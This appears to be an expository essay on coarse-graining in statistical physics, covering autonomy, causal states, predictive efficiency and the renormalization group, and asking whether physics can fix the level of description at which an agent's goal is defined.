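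Describing a crystal requires extra variables. The laws of physics are the same wherever a crystal's lattice sits, but every actual lattice has a particular position, which physicists describe as *breaking a symmetry*. Sliding the whole lattice sideways takes no energy, and a long, gentle wave of displacement takes very little, so the crystal smooths it out slowly. Physicists deriving a crystal's elastic properties keep these slow waves as variables along with density and momentum, which te Vrugt takes as evidence that they already use Robertson's criterion in practice.

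A gap in time scales separates all these variables from everything discarded. In *Coarse grains*, Schulman and Gaveau ask whether the gap could be used to find the variables without knowing in advance what to look for. They put two microstates in the same group when the system gets from one to the other quickly. One of their tests is a ring of ten magnetic spins, each up or down, which flip at random with probabilities that depend on energy and temperature. At low temperature, the departure from equilibrium that dies away most slowly shrinks by about 0.0013% per step, and the next slowest by 0.4%, some 300 times faster. The slowest one closely tracks the total magnetization. When they ran a clustering algorithm on the model at two other temperatures, nearly all the states in each group had the same or almost the same magnetization, although the algorithm had no information about magnetization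 beyond the dynamics.

A gap between slow and fast processes can also fix how many macrostates there should be. In *Macrostate Data Clustering*, Korenblum and Shalloway describe a particle moving randomly between two valleys separated by a hill. It explores its own valley quickly but rarely crosses the hill, so probability evens out slowly between the valleys, while every other process is much faster. This single slow process implies two macrostates, one for each valley. But Korenblum and Shalloway argue that the border between them should be fuzzy, with a particle at the hilltop belonging about equally to both, because a sharp line would bring fast motions back into the description. If they are right, a strict partition into cells is an approximation.

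### Limits of the criterion

Robertson admits that autonomy won't help physicists discover new coarse-grainings, only check whether they have succeeded. Te Vrugt finds this "way too pessimistic", since physicists have a standard formula for the projection and a standard list of slow variables to try. His point holds for many fluids and crystals. But physicists must choose the variables before they can use the formula, and the list can be incomplete. In a liquid that is turning into glass, neighbouring molecules trap one another. The density changes slowly, as expected, but so do products of density fluctuations, which the usual choice of variables leaves out. The memory then doesn't fade, and the material may never reach equilibrium.

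Some methods are more automatic, but they use a different criterion. *Coarse-graining dynamics to maximize irreversibility* (2025) merges microstates in the way that best preserves the difference between the system's behaviour forwards and backwards in time. Schulman and Gaveau's method needs a gap between time scales, and they say it breaks down if the time scales don't cluster.

The method also requires someone to choose a time scale. The paper's example is a particle hopping at random around a ring of 50 sites. Over 10 steps, the particle can't reach a site more than 10 places away, so distant sites are clearly different states. Over 1,000 steps, it could end up almost anywhere, which gives little basis for dividing the ring into groups. The two descriptions suit observers who look at different time intervals, and the dynamics alone doesn't determine which to use.

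Physicists and engineers sometimes coarse-grain because they can't solve the detailed problem, whether or not the coarse variables are autonomous. In a turbulent fluid, large and small eddies constantly affect each other, so the large ones have no closed law. Engineers still simulate only the large eddies, with a correction for the small ones, because their computers can't handle both. te Vrugt points out that wind park designers would use a finer simulation if they could run one. Similarly, he notes that cosmologists average the distribution of matter because they can't solve Einstein's equations for the actual distribution. Robertson rejected limited instruments as a general justification for coarse-graining, but they are a good enough reason in these cases.

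### Should a goal use self-predicting variables?

Robertson and te Vrugt offer autonomy as a test for descriptions of physical systems, but neither applies it to goals. Extending it to goals needs a separate philosophical argument, and the most promising one is practical. An agent has to predict where its actions will lead, which is much easier if the variables in its goal obey a closed law. That law has to include the agent's action, so that the next macrostate $m_{t+1}$ is some function $F(m_t, a_t)$ of the present macrostate $m_t$ and the action $a_t$. For example, a book on a shelf stays where it was put unless somebody pushes it.

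The total energy $E$ of an isolated system never changes, so its present value predicts its future perfectly, and no macrovariable could be more autonomous. But if an agent inside the system has the utility function $U = g(E)$, every action leaves the energy at its initial value $E_0$ and leads to the same utility $g(E_0)$, so the goal gives the agent no reason to do anything. The energy still satisfies the version of the criterion that includes actions, since $F(E, a) = E$ for every $a$. To exclude it, we have to bring back the previous section's requirement that actions make a difference, which is about control, not prediction. An agent outside the system could change $E$ by adding heat, but then the system wouldn't be isolated and its present energy alone would no longer predict its future energy.

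A preference for durable variables leads towards conserved quantities such as total energy, which nobody is likely to adopt as a goal. Fewer variables remain slow over longer time scales, and an isolated gas left for long enough has no macroscopic features except those fixed by its conserved quantities and its container. People want energy in temporary arrangements, such as a warm kitchen with a cold fridge in it.

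Requiring that a variable also be controllable doesn't fix the criterion, because a variable can be both predictable and controllable without being worth caring about. For example, the number of uranium atoms in a particular rock on the far side of the Moon falls by a simple law, halving every few billion years. A space mission could change that number by removing some of the rock, but this still wouldn't give anyone a reason to care about it.

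Conversely, people care about some variables that can't be predicted from themselves. The residents of the stone house want warm air, but the air temperature can't be predicted from its current value alone, while the wall temperature can. An engineer who could include only variables of the second kind in the goal would have to aim for warm walls. With the windows open in January, the walls could stay at the target temperature for an hour while the residents shivered.

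The rule would exclude nothing if it required only that a goal's variables belong to some larger set with autonomous dynamics. It would allow the residents' goal, because air and wall temperature together form such a set. It would also allow a goal defined over any other macrovariable, because every macrovariable is a function of the complete microstate, and the future microstate of an isolated system can always be predicted from its present one.

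The survival of one person is a harder case for the criterion than air temperature, because no short list of extra variables would close the law. Whether a woman who is alive now will be alive tomorrow morning may depend on a small clot in one artery. The number of deaths in her country this year is far easier to predict from last year's, but her family's goal is for her to survive. During an operation, her surgeon watches her blood pressure and oxygen level because they help to predict the next few minutes. But if both readings stayed perfect until a sudden haemorrhage killed her, the surgeon would not have achieved most of the goal.

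## Building macrostates from a question

Physicists can use autonomy to test a set of variables, but not to find one that passes. Shalizi and Moore propose a method for finding one, provided that somebody first decides what to predict. An observer starts with a few interesting, measurable quantities and checks how well their present values predict their future values. The observer then adds missing variables or drops distinctions that don't help, until the predictions are as good as possible. Good macrostates are the ones at which this process ends. Once the observer has chosen the starting quantities, the physics of the system determines what those macrostates are.

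Shalizi and Moore think macrostates have to involve both choice and discovery. If macrostates only reflected an observer's ignorance, an ice cube would melt because someone had become ignorant enough about it. Physicists also have well-tested theories of the same fluid at several levels of description, whereas purely objective macrostates would allow only one correct level.

### Causal states

Suppose someone records an observable at regular intervals. Let $\overleftarrow{s}$ be the record so far and $\overrightarrow{s}$ the future record. Two histories belong to the same *causal state* exactly when they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

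$$\overleftarrow{s} \sim \overleftarrow{s}' \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \Pr(\overrightarrow{s} \mid \overleftarrow{s}) = \Pr(\overrightarrow{s} \mid \overleftarrow{s}').$$

For example, suppose a traffic light repeatedly shows red for two minutes and then green for one, and someone notes its colour once a minute. Seeing red isn't enough to predict the next colour, because a history that ends "green, red" leads to another red, while one that ends "red, red" leads to green. Earlier observations don't change these predictions. Together with the histories that end in green, these make three causal states for a light with two colours.

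No grouping coarser than the causal states predicts the observable as well. If a grouping of histories predicts as well as the whole record, all the histories in each group must give the same future probabilities. Otherwise, knowing which one occurred would improve the prediction. Each group therefore lies inside a single causal state, so the grouping either matches the causal states or refines them (ignoring histories with zero probability). Causal states also have autonomous dynamics, meaning that the current causal state and the next observation determine the next causal state without the older record.

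Putting every history into one state would also give autonomous dynamics, since the system would always be in that state. Shalizi and Moore can reject this trivial solution because their states have to predict the chosen observable. With only one state, the best forecast for the traffic light would be red with probability two-thirds, every minute.

### Adding and removing variables

Sometimes the observer's first choice of variables is already right. The current pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas near equilibrium predict their own future values as well as any longer record of them could.

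The present strength of a magnetic field isn't enough to predict how a piece of iron will respond to it. If an experimenter raises the field and then lowers it, the iron stays partly magnetized, to a degree that depends on the fields it has been in before. Physicists call this *hysteresis*. To predict the response, the experimenter can either keep the whole history of applied fields or add one variable, the iron's present magnetization, which makes the history unnecessary.

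A set of variables can usually be completed in more than one way. For an ideal gas with known pressure and volume, either temperature or the number of molecules would complete the set. Shalizi and Moore leave the choice to convenience, but warn that instruments may not be able to measure any of the candidates, in which case the observer has to keep using the history.

Glassy materials look like a counterexample because their memory effects extend over a wide range of times. In spin glasses, the magnetic equivalent of ordinary glass, the response to an oscillating field varies with the field's frequency across sixteen orders of magnitude. Spin glasses have many low-energy arrangements, separated by barriers of different heights, and can take a very long time to move between them. Shalizi and Moore's solution is to use the probability of each arrangement as a macrovariable. The present probabilities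 then replace the history, but the number of variables is enormous.

Other observers start with too much detail. In a nematic liquid crystal, the rod-shaped molecules tend to line up, and physicists call their average direction the *director*. The rods are the same when flipped end to end, so "up" and "down" describe one physical state. An observer who didn't know this and recorded the director as an arrow would find that the arrowhead was placed at random. They could merge each pair of opposite arrows and predict just as well.

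The causal states also depend on the time between observations. If someone measures the pressure and internal energy of a litre of gas once a year, last year's readings don't help predict this year's. Every history then gives the same probabilities for future readings, so there is only one causal state.

### A cubic centimetre of argon

Shalizi and Moore quantify the benefit of coarse-graining. The *statistical complexity* $C_\mu$ is the average number of bits needed to specify the causal state. The *predictive information* $E$ is how many bits the past provides about the future. When the observed variables are their own causal states, $E = C_\mu - h$, where $h$ is the new uncertainty added at each time step. The ratio $E/C_\mu$ is the *predictive efficiency*, the fraction of the information in the causal state that helps predict the future.

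They work it out for the cubic centimetre of argon mentioned earlier, comparing its internal energy with its microstate.

| Description | Time step | $C_\mu$ (bits) | $h$ (bits) | $E$ (bits) | $E/C_\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal energy | 1 millisecond | 33.3 | 4.4 | 28.9 | 0.87 |
| Microstate | 1 nanosecond | $6.6 \times 10^{20}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{20}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.5 |

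The microstate contains about $10^{19}$ times as much predictive information as the internal energy, but half of its total information is useless for predicting even a nanosecond ahead. The comparison also favors the microstate, because its time step is a million times shorter. The efficiency of the internal energy would be almost 1 at one nanosecond, while that of the microstate would be almost 0 at one millisecond.

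Shalizi and Moore use this ratio to define *emergence*. One set of causal variables emerges from another if it is a coarse-graining of the other and has higher predictive efficiency. In this sense, thermodynamics emerges from the mechanics of molecules. Shalizi and Moore report that James Crutchfield, who helped develop the theory of causal states, calls the opposite case "submergence".

Submergence can happen even with a variable that physicists would consider good. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) study a standard model of a gas in two connected chambers in *Software in the natural world*. At each step, one of the $n$ molecules, chosen at random, moves to the other chamber with probability $q$. If there are $z$ molecules on the left, this number falls by one with probability $qz/n$ and rises by one with probability $q(n-z)/n$. Neither probability depends on which molecules are where,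 so the number on the left has autonomous dynamics.

With 1,000 molecules and $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the microstate takes 1,000 bits to specify, about 994 of which are predictive. The number of molecules on the left takes about 6 bits, of which 4.5 are predictive. Its efficiency is 0.75, compared with 0.99 for the microstate, so it doesn't emerge by Shalizi and Moore's definition. It does seem to emerge by the standard in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024), which requires a coarse-grained theory that predicts accurately from much less data than the microscopic description contains. *Properties of Persistent Mutual Information and Emergence* (2012) criticizes the efficiency definition for having too few examples to judge it by. This example counts against the definition, at least as a general test for good macrovariables.

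Shalizi and Moore list several puzzles that their account leaves open:

- Many good macrovariables, such as energy and volume, add up across the parts of a system. They suspect that this is because sums over nearly independent parts behave more regularly as the system grows.
- Almost all good macrovariables are derivatives of *thermodynamic potentials*, functions such as free energy. Physicists may simply have selected the potentials for this property.
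- Temperature is useful for almost every material, but the director is useless for most of them. They say that nobody, as far as they know, can explain why some variables are reusable.
- They assume that it is legitimate to describe a large mechanical system with probabilities, and don't derive it.

The puzzle about temperature matters most for goals. The choice of starting question would matter less if every question led to the same few variables.

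### Trading accuracy for cost

Causal states keep all predictive information, even when it helps little and is hard to compute. Modelers usually accept some error to save effort. *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* (Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues, 2015) makes this trade-off explicit in a framework called *State Space Compression*.

The scientist starts with the dynamics of the microstate $x$ and an observable $\omega$ to predict. They must also decide how bad each possible error would be, and how much each future time matters. They then look for a macrostate $y$ and three maps:

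$$x_0 \xrightarrow{\ \pi\ } y_0 \xrightarrow{\ \phi\ } y_t \xrightarrow{\ \rho\ } \omega'_t.$$

The map $\pi$ compresses the initial microstate, $\phi$ carries the macrostate forward in time, and $\rho$ turns the result into a prediction $\omega'_t$ of the observable. The best choice minimizes

$$K(\pi, \phi, \rho) = \kappa\, C_{\text{comp}} + \alpha\, C_{\text{err}},$$

where $C_{\text{comp}}$ is the cost of measuring the initial state and computing the maps, and $C_{\text{err}}$ is the average error over the future times that matter. The constants $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ set how much computation a given gain in accuracy is worth.

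Wolpert and colleagues give the example of predicting the centre of mass of a flock of birds. Following 1,000 birds takes 6,000 numbers, three for each bird's position and three for its velocity. Fifteen numbers might be enough: three for the centre of mass, three for the flock's total momentum and nine for an ellipsoid fitted to its shape. But they would be of little use for predicting where one particular bird was going.

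The macrostate doesn't have to include the observable. In another example, a wall slides slowly down a cylinder with gas on both sides, and the scientist wants to predict the temperature and pressure of each gas. The wall's position is a sufficient macrostate, because $\rho$ maps it to all four quantities, given the known starting conditions.

Wolpert and colleagues object that earlier work on compression leaves out what the compression is for. Some of it would allow a map that sends every microstate to the same constant, because a constant's future value is always known. This is a fair objection to using autonomy alone, but not to Shalizi and Moore, who start from observables that somebody wants to predict. A more important difference between the two methods is that statistical complexity measures the information a description has to store, while $C_{\text{comp}}$ also includes the work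 of calculating how the macrostate changes, which can be slow even when the description has few variables.

In their published reply, *Understanding and Designing Complex Systems*, Crutchfield, James and colleagues object to claims about the new method that they consider potentially misleading. They point out that *rate-distortion theory*, the mathematics of compression that allows some error, already provides systematic ways to approximate the best predictive model. Wolpert and colleagues also cite earlier work that coarse-grains causal states by giving up some predictive information to save memory. Accepting some error was therefore not new, though accounting for the resources needed to run the model does seem to be.

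With that addition, the scientist must also choose an observable, a measure of error, a weighting of future times, a measure of cost, and how to trade cost against error. Wolpert and colleagues recommend fitting all of these to the problem, and accept that the true optimum will often be impractical or even impossible to compute.

### Could physics rank the questions?

The two-chamber gas with three molecules shows how much the choice of macrostates depends on the question. Suppose someone can see every molecule and asks whether all three are in the same half of the box. Rosas and colleagues adapt causal states to cases like this by grouping microstate histories according to what they imply about a chosen variable's future. Two macrostates are enough here, "together" and "split". With $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the molecules go from together to split with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and from split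 to together with probability $\tfrac{1}{6}$, whichever half holds more molecules.

If the question is whether at least two molecules are on the left, two macrostates are too few. With three on the left, the answer can't change at the next step, but with two on the left it changes with probability $\tfrac{1}{3}$. To predict the answer, we need to know the number on the left, which has four possible values. The molecules follow the same law whichever question we ask, and that law gives no reason to prefer one question over another.

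Shalizi and Moore conclude that "Nature has no preferred questions", although every question has a definite answer. On their account, physicists can describe the same fluid by local densities or by totals for the whole vessel because the two descriptions answer different questions. This is a serious problem for any plan to derive the right level of description for a goal from the physics. An agent could use its goal as the starting question, but it would then need the goal before building the macrostates.

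Predictive efficiency assigns each description a number that depends on the dynamics, and it works well when the question is already fixed. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) notes that merging a redundant predictive description into causal states keeps all the predictive information and never increases the memory required. The efficiency therefore can't fall. *On the complexity and the information content of cosmic structures* (2016) uses the ratio to choose between scales, taking the scale with the highest ratio as the one at which prediction is most efficient.

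The efficiency ratio does not always rank one question above another. Rosas and colleagues describe a ring of $n$ lights. At each step, a light is on if an odd number of lights among itself and its two neighbours were on before. Each light is counted three times in all, so whether the total number of lit lights is odd or even never changes. This one bit predicts its own future perfectly and has an efficiency of 1. The complete pattern of lights also has an efficiency of 1, because the rule is deterministic. The ratio therefore gives the same score to the most detailed question anyone could ask about the ring and to one of the least detailed.

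For argon, the efficiency of the microstate falls from 0.5 to almost 0 when the time step grows from a nanosecond to a millisecond. Ranking questions would therefore also require someone to choose how far ahead to look, and that choice is already part of a question.

Even a ranking without these problems would measure only how easily people can answer a question, and a predictable answer need not matter to anyone, as with the uranium atoms on the Moon. Wolpert and colleagues suggest that a similar problem arose in the evolution of the brain, which has to predict whatever affects an animal's survival and reproduction while using as little energy as possible. In that case the animal's needs determine the questions, so the questions differ for a rabbit and a hawk in the same field.

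## Renormalization and the details that survive at large scales

One method in physics, the *renormalization group*, does seem to rank variables without first specifying what anyone wants to predict. It describes a system at larger and larger scales and tracks which of its features gain influence and which fade. If that ranking came from the physics alone, an agent could use it to choose the level at which to define its goal. *Pathology-Free Real-Space Renormalization Group Theory on an Inverse Limit Space* (Arz, 2026) traces the procedure to Leo Kadanoff, who grouped the neighbouring parts of a magnet into blocks in 1966, and Kenneth Wilson, who turned this into a general theory in the early 1970s.

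### From spins to blocks

The usual introduction is the *Ising model*, a simplified magnet. It is a chain or grid of spins, each either up ($+1$) or down ($-1$), in which neighbours tend to agree. The probability of a whole pattern of spins is

$$P(s) \propto \exp\Big(K \sum_{\langle i,j\rangle} s_i s_j\Big),$$

where the sum runs over pairs of neighbours. The *coupling* $K$ measures how strongly neighbours tend to agree, relative to the temperature. In a very hot magnet, $K$ is close to 0 and the spins behave like independent coin flips. In a cold one, $K$ is large.

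One renormalization step goes as follows:

1. Group neighbouring spins into blocks, and choose a rule that gives each block a single spin.
2. Add up the probabilities of all the detailed patterns that lead to the same block spins.
3. Find the couplings that would give the block spins these probabilities directly.
4. Shrink the picture until the blocks are as far apart as the original spins were, and start again.

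Summing out the detail is ordinary coarse-graining. Renormalization also puts the law for the blocks in the same form as the law for the individual spins, so physicists can compare the two to see which couplings have grown.

### A chain of spins

In one dimension the calculation takes a few lines. Singh and Singh (2024), in *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains*, keep every second spin and sum over the rest, a rule known as *decimation*. Take a removed spin $s_2$ between two kept spins, $s_1$ and $s_3$. It contributes a factor $e^{K s_2 (s_1 + s_3)}$ to the probability. Summing this over $s_2 = \pm 1$ gives $2\cosh 2K$ if the kept spins agree and 2 if they disagree, so the removed spin favours agreement by a factor of $\cosh 2K$. A direct coupling $K'$ between the kept spins would favour agreement by $e^{K'}/e^{-K'} = e^{2K'}$. Setting the two equal gives

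$$K' = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \cosh 2K.$$

Starting from $K = 1$, three steps give the following.

| Steps | Original spacing of the remaining neighbours | $K$ | Chance that neighbours agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 88% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 79% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 56% |

There is no approximation here. The kept spins have exactly the probabilities they had in the original chain.

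A *fixed point* is a coupling that the step leaves unchanged. The chain has one at $K = 0$, where the spins are independent, and one at $K = \infty$, where they all agree. Repeating the step moves every other coupling toward 0. A coupling that starts at $K = 10$ takes nearly thirty steps to fade, and by then the remaining neighbours are spins that were originally hundreds of millions of spins apart. So at any temperature above absolute zero, a long enough chain looks disordered at large scales.

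### Growing and shrinking disturbances

A square grid behaves differently, because it can stay ordered at low temperatures. It flows towards complete order below a critical temperature and towards disorder above it. At exactly the critical temperature, it flows to a third fixed point, where the pattern of spins has the same statistics at every scale.

Now suppose that a coupling differs from its value at a fixed point by a small amount $\delta$, and that each block is $b$ spins wide. After one step, the difference is

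$$\delta' = b^{\,y}\,\delta.$$

If $y$ is positive, the disturbance grows as the steps repeat, and the coupling is *RG-relevant*. If $y$ is negative, the disturbance shrinks, and the coupling is *RG-irrelevant*. (In general $\delta$ refers to a combination of couplings, and $y = 0$ is a borderline case.) For the chain, Singh and Singh find growth factors of 0 and 1 at the two fixed points. A phase transition needs a factor above 1, so the chain has no transition.

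The square grid has two important RG-relevant quantities: the distance from the critical temperature, with $y = 1$, and an applied magnetic field, with $y = 15/8$. These exponents follow from how quickly correlations fall with distance $r$ at the critical point. *Faithfulness of Real-Space Renormalization Group Maps* (Akamatsu and Kawashima, 2024) gives this decay as $r^{-2}$ for local energies and $r^{-1/4}$ for spins. Halving the decay powers, 2 and 1/4, and subtracting the results from the grid's two dimensions gives $2 - 1 = 1$ for temperature and $2 - 1/8 = 15/8$ for the field.

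With blocks two spins wide, a small error in the temperature doubles at each step, and a small field grows by a factor of about 3.7. A coupling with $y = -2$ would shrink to a quarter of its size at each step. After ten steps, each block is 1,024 spins wide, and that coupling would be about a millionth of its initial size.

This explains *universality*, the fact that very different materials behave alike near their critical points. Two materials may differ in thousands of microscopic details, but if all the differences are RG-irrelevant, both materials flow to the same fixed point. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) points out that the Ising model describes fluctuations of magnetism in a ferromagnet, of density in a fluid at its critical point, and of composition in a mixture of two liquids about to separate.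 *Data Field Theory* (2026) notes that the critical exponents hardly depend on the type of interaction or the shape of the lattice. The number of dimensions does matter, as the chain and the grid show.

Shalizi and Moore had no explanation for why a few macrovariables are useful for so many materials. Universality partly explains this, at least near critical points, and it is the most encouraging result so far for anyone who hopes that physics can determine which variables to use in defining a goal.

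### More than one way to block

Physicists still have to choose a rule in the first step of the procedure. Decimation keeps one spin from each block and ignores the others. The majority rule gives each block the value that most of its spins have and breaks ties at random.

Akamatsu and Kawashima compared decimation and the majority rule on simulated critical grids of up to 4,096 by 4,096 spins. Under decimation, neighbours on the new grid are spins that used to be further apart, so the correlation at any fixed distance falls by about 16% per step and eventually vanishes. Under the majority rule, it settles to a nonzero curve, a property they call *faithfulness*. Physicists who know to rescale the correlations can still extract the right exponents from decimation. Akamatsu and Kawashima also tried weighting the four spins in a block unequally. Weights of 1, ½, ½ and ½ were faithful, but weights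 of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ weren't, because the first spin outweighs the other three combined and the rule is just decimation. Physicists have long assumed that the majority rule is faithful, but nobody has proved it.

The majority rule also works better on some grids than on others. On the square grid, it reaches the correct exponents by the second step, according to *The surprising convergence of the Monte Carlo renormalization group* (2017). On the cubic grid, its successive estimates of the temperature exponent are about 1.42, 1.51 and 1.55, compared with a final value of 1.59, and they haven't settled after five steps.

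The majority rule fails completely for an antiferromagnet, a material in which neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions. At low temperature the spins form a checkerboard. Every two-by-two block then contains two up spins and two down spins, so every vote is a tie and the block spins are random, even though the original material is perfectly ordered. *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations* (van Enter, Fernández and Sokal, 1992) mentions this case and a remedy, redesigning the shape of the blocks. It also quotes the physicist Michael Fisher's remark that there is "not just one renormalization group" and that a good one must be "apt" for the problem at hand.

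Their main result is that for some rules, the third step can't be carried out at all, because no reasonable set of couplings gives the block spins the right probabilities. Suppose we fix all the block spins in a wide region except the one in the middle. The original spins inside the blocks can still vary, and at low temperature they may line up in one of two ways. Block spins outside the region can tip them toward either one, and the original spins in turn affect the middle block spin. The middle block spin therefore depends on blocks arbitrarily far away, even though all the block spins in between are fixed. Couplings whose influence fades with distance can't reproduce that. van Enter and colleagues proved that this happens at low temperatures for decimation on grids of two or more dimensions, and for the majority rule on the square grid with blocks of seven by seven spins.

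Arz notes that the proven failures are mainly at low temperatures and that few of them reach the critical point, so they don't refute the renormalization group where physicists rely on it most. Whether the usual maps are well defined at the critical point is still an open question. Arz proposes working with a sequence of finite grids, where suitable couplings always exist, and proves that this gives a well-defined procedure on a suitable set of interactions.

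### Choosing blocks by what they reveal about distant ones

Information theory may supply a blocking rule where the physics doesn't. In *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017) propose a criterion that isn't specific to any material. Let $V$ be the spins in a small region and $E$ the spins far away, with a buffer zone between them. Among all summaries $H$ of $V$ of a given size, the criterion selects the one that carries the most information about the distant spins, measured by the mutual information $I(H;E)$. They trained neural networks to find such summaries from samples of the system alone.

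For two-by-two blocks of the Ising model, the network weighted all four spins equally, which amounts to Kadanoff's block spin. Repeating the procedure located the critical temperature to within 1% and gave $1.0 \pm 0.15$ for an exponent whose exact value is 1. A harder test was the dimer model, in which tiles cover a grid so that each site belongs to exactly one tile. Its large-scale variables resemble an electric field rather than tiles. Theorists had found this field by a clever change of variables, and the network found it too. Koch-Janusz and Ringel then added pairs of extra spins that were tightly linked to each other and to nothing else. Although the pairs formed a conspicuous, regular pattern, the network gave them zero weight.

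Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, put this on firmer ground. They use the *information bottleneck*, a method of compression that minimizes

$$I(V;H) - \beta\, I(H;E).$$

The first term penalizes a long summary, the second rewards information about $E$, and $\beta$ sets their relative weight. For small $\beta$ the best summary is empty. When $\beta$ reaches a certain threshold, the summary begins to track one feature of the region. Gordon and colleagues prove that when the buffer is thick, this feature is the region's most RG-relevant quantity, which for the Ising model at its critical point is the magnetization.

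This agreement between two unrelated definitions of relevance is striking, but someone had to choose $E$. The compression method works for any $E$, and Gordon and colleagues state that relevant features are meaningful only relative to a task. Choosing the distant spins means asking what can be learned from a region about places far away. That is an excellent question for a physicist studying critical points, but Shalizi and Moore's point that nature has no preferred questions applies to it too.

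Later work has made the method more general, but physicists still have to choose what to preserve. *Compression theory for inhomogeneous systems* (2023) extends the method to irregular materials by giving each region its own rule, and still scores a summary by the information it carries about a distant environment. *Renormalization group and long-range conditional mutual information in hierarchical models* (2026) requires each step to preserve all the information a region carries about the rest of the system, but allows purely internal information to be discarded. This requirement is close to one theory of where concepts come from. *Exact and Near-Exact Inverse Renormalization Group with Constrained Monte Carlo* (2026) learns a generalized majority rule by adjusting its parameters until selected observables match those of a real sample of the same size, so the choice is which observables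 to match.

### Parameters and states

Machta and colleagues ask how well an experimenter could infer each parameter of a model from data. They measure this with the *Fisher information*, which is high when a small change in a parameter noticeably changes what the experimenter observes.

Their first example is a particle that hops along a line. Seven parameters give the chances that it stays put or moves one, two or three sites to either side. After a single hop, all seven are equally easy to infer. After many hops, the data are sensitive mainly to three combinations of the parameters: the rate at which particles appear or vanish, the average drift, and the rate of spreading. The other combinations become steadily harder to detect. This is why the diffusion equation describes so many different systems, and why nobody can infer the bond angle of a water molecule from watching ink spread in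 a glass.

They then gave a 64-by-64 Ising model thirteen parameters (a magnetic field and twelve couplings between nearby spins) and observed fewer of its spins at each step. The information about temperature and field hardly fell, while the information about everything else shrank each time. *Information loss under coarse-graining* (2017) suggests a general test that identifies the relevant directions as those whose Fisher information doesn't shrink, even for systems where nobody knows how to carry out a renormalization step.

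In both models, the ranking of parameters by importance appeared only after the observations became coarse. Someone who sees every spin can clearly detect the couplings that seem unimportant at large scales. *Information geometry of continuum limits in lattice field theory* (2026) makes the same point for a model from particle physics. Parameter directions that fade when only long-distance behaviour is observed don't generally fade in the full distribution.

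This result also isn't enough to define a goal. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes compressing a system's *states* from compressing its *parameters*. A coupling is a parameter of the law that makes some patterns more likely than others, and it is the same whichever pattern occurs. A utility function assigns values to the patterns themselves, which are states. An agent that learns that a magnet's large-scale statistics depend on only two parameters knows which features of the law it can safely ignore, but it can't conclude from this that two patterns produced by the same law have the same value.

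### A message in the spins

Suppose that an army stores its orders on a magnetic strip. Each letter takes five spins, with A as 1 and Z as 26 in binary, and with 1 for up and 0 for down. Here are two orders:

- FIRE: 00110 01001 10010 00101
- HALT: 01000 00001 01100 10100

Applying the majority rule to blocks of five turns both orders into 0000, because every block in them has more zeros than ones. A blank strip also becomes 0000, as do 65,536 patterns of twenty spins in all. A soldier's goal of carrying out the order correctly assigns different values to FIRE and HALT, so no function of the block spins can express it.

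A better blocking rule wouldn't necessarily help. If the letters carry no information about distant parts of the magnet, Koch-Janusz and Ringel's criterion would discard them, just as it discarded the extra pairs of spins. That would be correct for its purpose, because RG-relevance measures influence on the magnet's long-distance behaviour, which is the same whichever order is on the strip.

Running the procedure backwards doesn't recover the order either. *Dreaming up scale invariance via inverse renormalization group* (2025) trains small networks to turn a coarse grid of spins into a finer one, and three adjustable parameters are enough to produce patterns whose statistics are close to those of a real critical magnet. The networks fill in typical detail, which is enough for someone studying the magnet, but the soldier needs the particular pattern that the officer wrote.

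### Irrelevant couplings that matter

RG-irrelevant details aren't always negligible, even for quantities that are more clearly physical than messages. Physicists call the exceptions *dangerously irrelevant variables*.

The standard example is a model of a magnet in which the local magnetization $\varphi$ can take any value. Ignoring fluctuations, its free energy per unit volume is

$$f(\varphi) = \tfrac{1}{2} t \varphi^2 + u \varphi^4 - h\varphi,$$

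where $t$ is the distance from the critical temperature, $h$ is the applied field and $u$ is the *quartic coupling*. The magnet settles at the $\varphi$ that makes $f$ smallest. Near the fixed point that governs this model above four dimensions, $u$ has the exponent $y = 4 - d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. In five dimensions it therefore halves every time the blocks double in width. By the definition given earlier, it is RG-irrelevant.

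Set $h = 0$ and consider what happens on each side of the critical temperature. Above it, $t$ is positive and $f$ is smallest at $\varphi = 0$, whatever the value of $u$. Anyone who asks about the magnetization there can forget about $u$. Below it, $t$ is negative, and the minimum is at

$$\varphi = \pm\sqrt{\frac{|t|}{4u}}, \qquad f = -\frac{t^2}{16u}.$$

With $t = -1$, a coupling of 0.25 gives a magnetization of 1, and a coupling of 0.0025 gives 10. As $u$ approaches zero, the magnetization and the free energy both diverge. Only the quartic term keeps the magnetization finite, so it can't be dropped however small it gets. Van Enter and colleagues give the same $1/u$ divergence and explain that it breaks the usual relations between critical exponents.

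Van Enter and colleagues describe a case that resembles the five-dimensional magnet but probably occurs in three dimensions. The spins can point in any direction in a plane, like compass needles, but the crystal slightly favours six of those directions. This preference is RG-irrelevant at the critical point, but below the critical temperature it determines whether the magnet's response to a small change in the field is finite or infinite.

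So even a physicist can't delete a variable just because its exponent is negative. The exponent measures how fast the variable shrinks, but the physicist also has to know how the quantity of interest behaves as the variable goes to zero. An engineer who wanted the five-dimensional magnet to have a magnetization of exactly 10 would have to care a great deal about $u$.

### Goals about large and lasting outcomes

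There is still a good case for taking RG-relevance seriously. Many goals that governments and large organizations pursue concern averages over wide regions and long periods, such as how much a country's rivers flood over a century or how far the sea rises. Suppose that utility depends smoothly on the properties of blocks that are $L$ units wide, and that a coupling has a negative exponent $y$. An error of $\delta$ in that coupling then shifts the corresponding block-level coupling by only about $L^{y}\delta$. With $L = 1{,}000$ and $y = -2$, this is a millionth of the original error, so the agent could be badly wrong about the coupling and lose almost no utility. Because of universality, the agent also doesn't need to know which of many microscopic theories is true.

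A defender of this view can also answer the message example. A battle follows if the soldiers read FIRE but not if they read HALT, and that difference is visible from a great distance. A government that cares about how many people die can define its goal in terms of deaths, without mentioning the letters on the strip.
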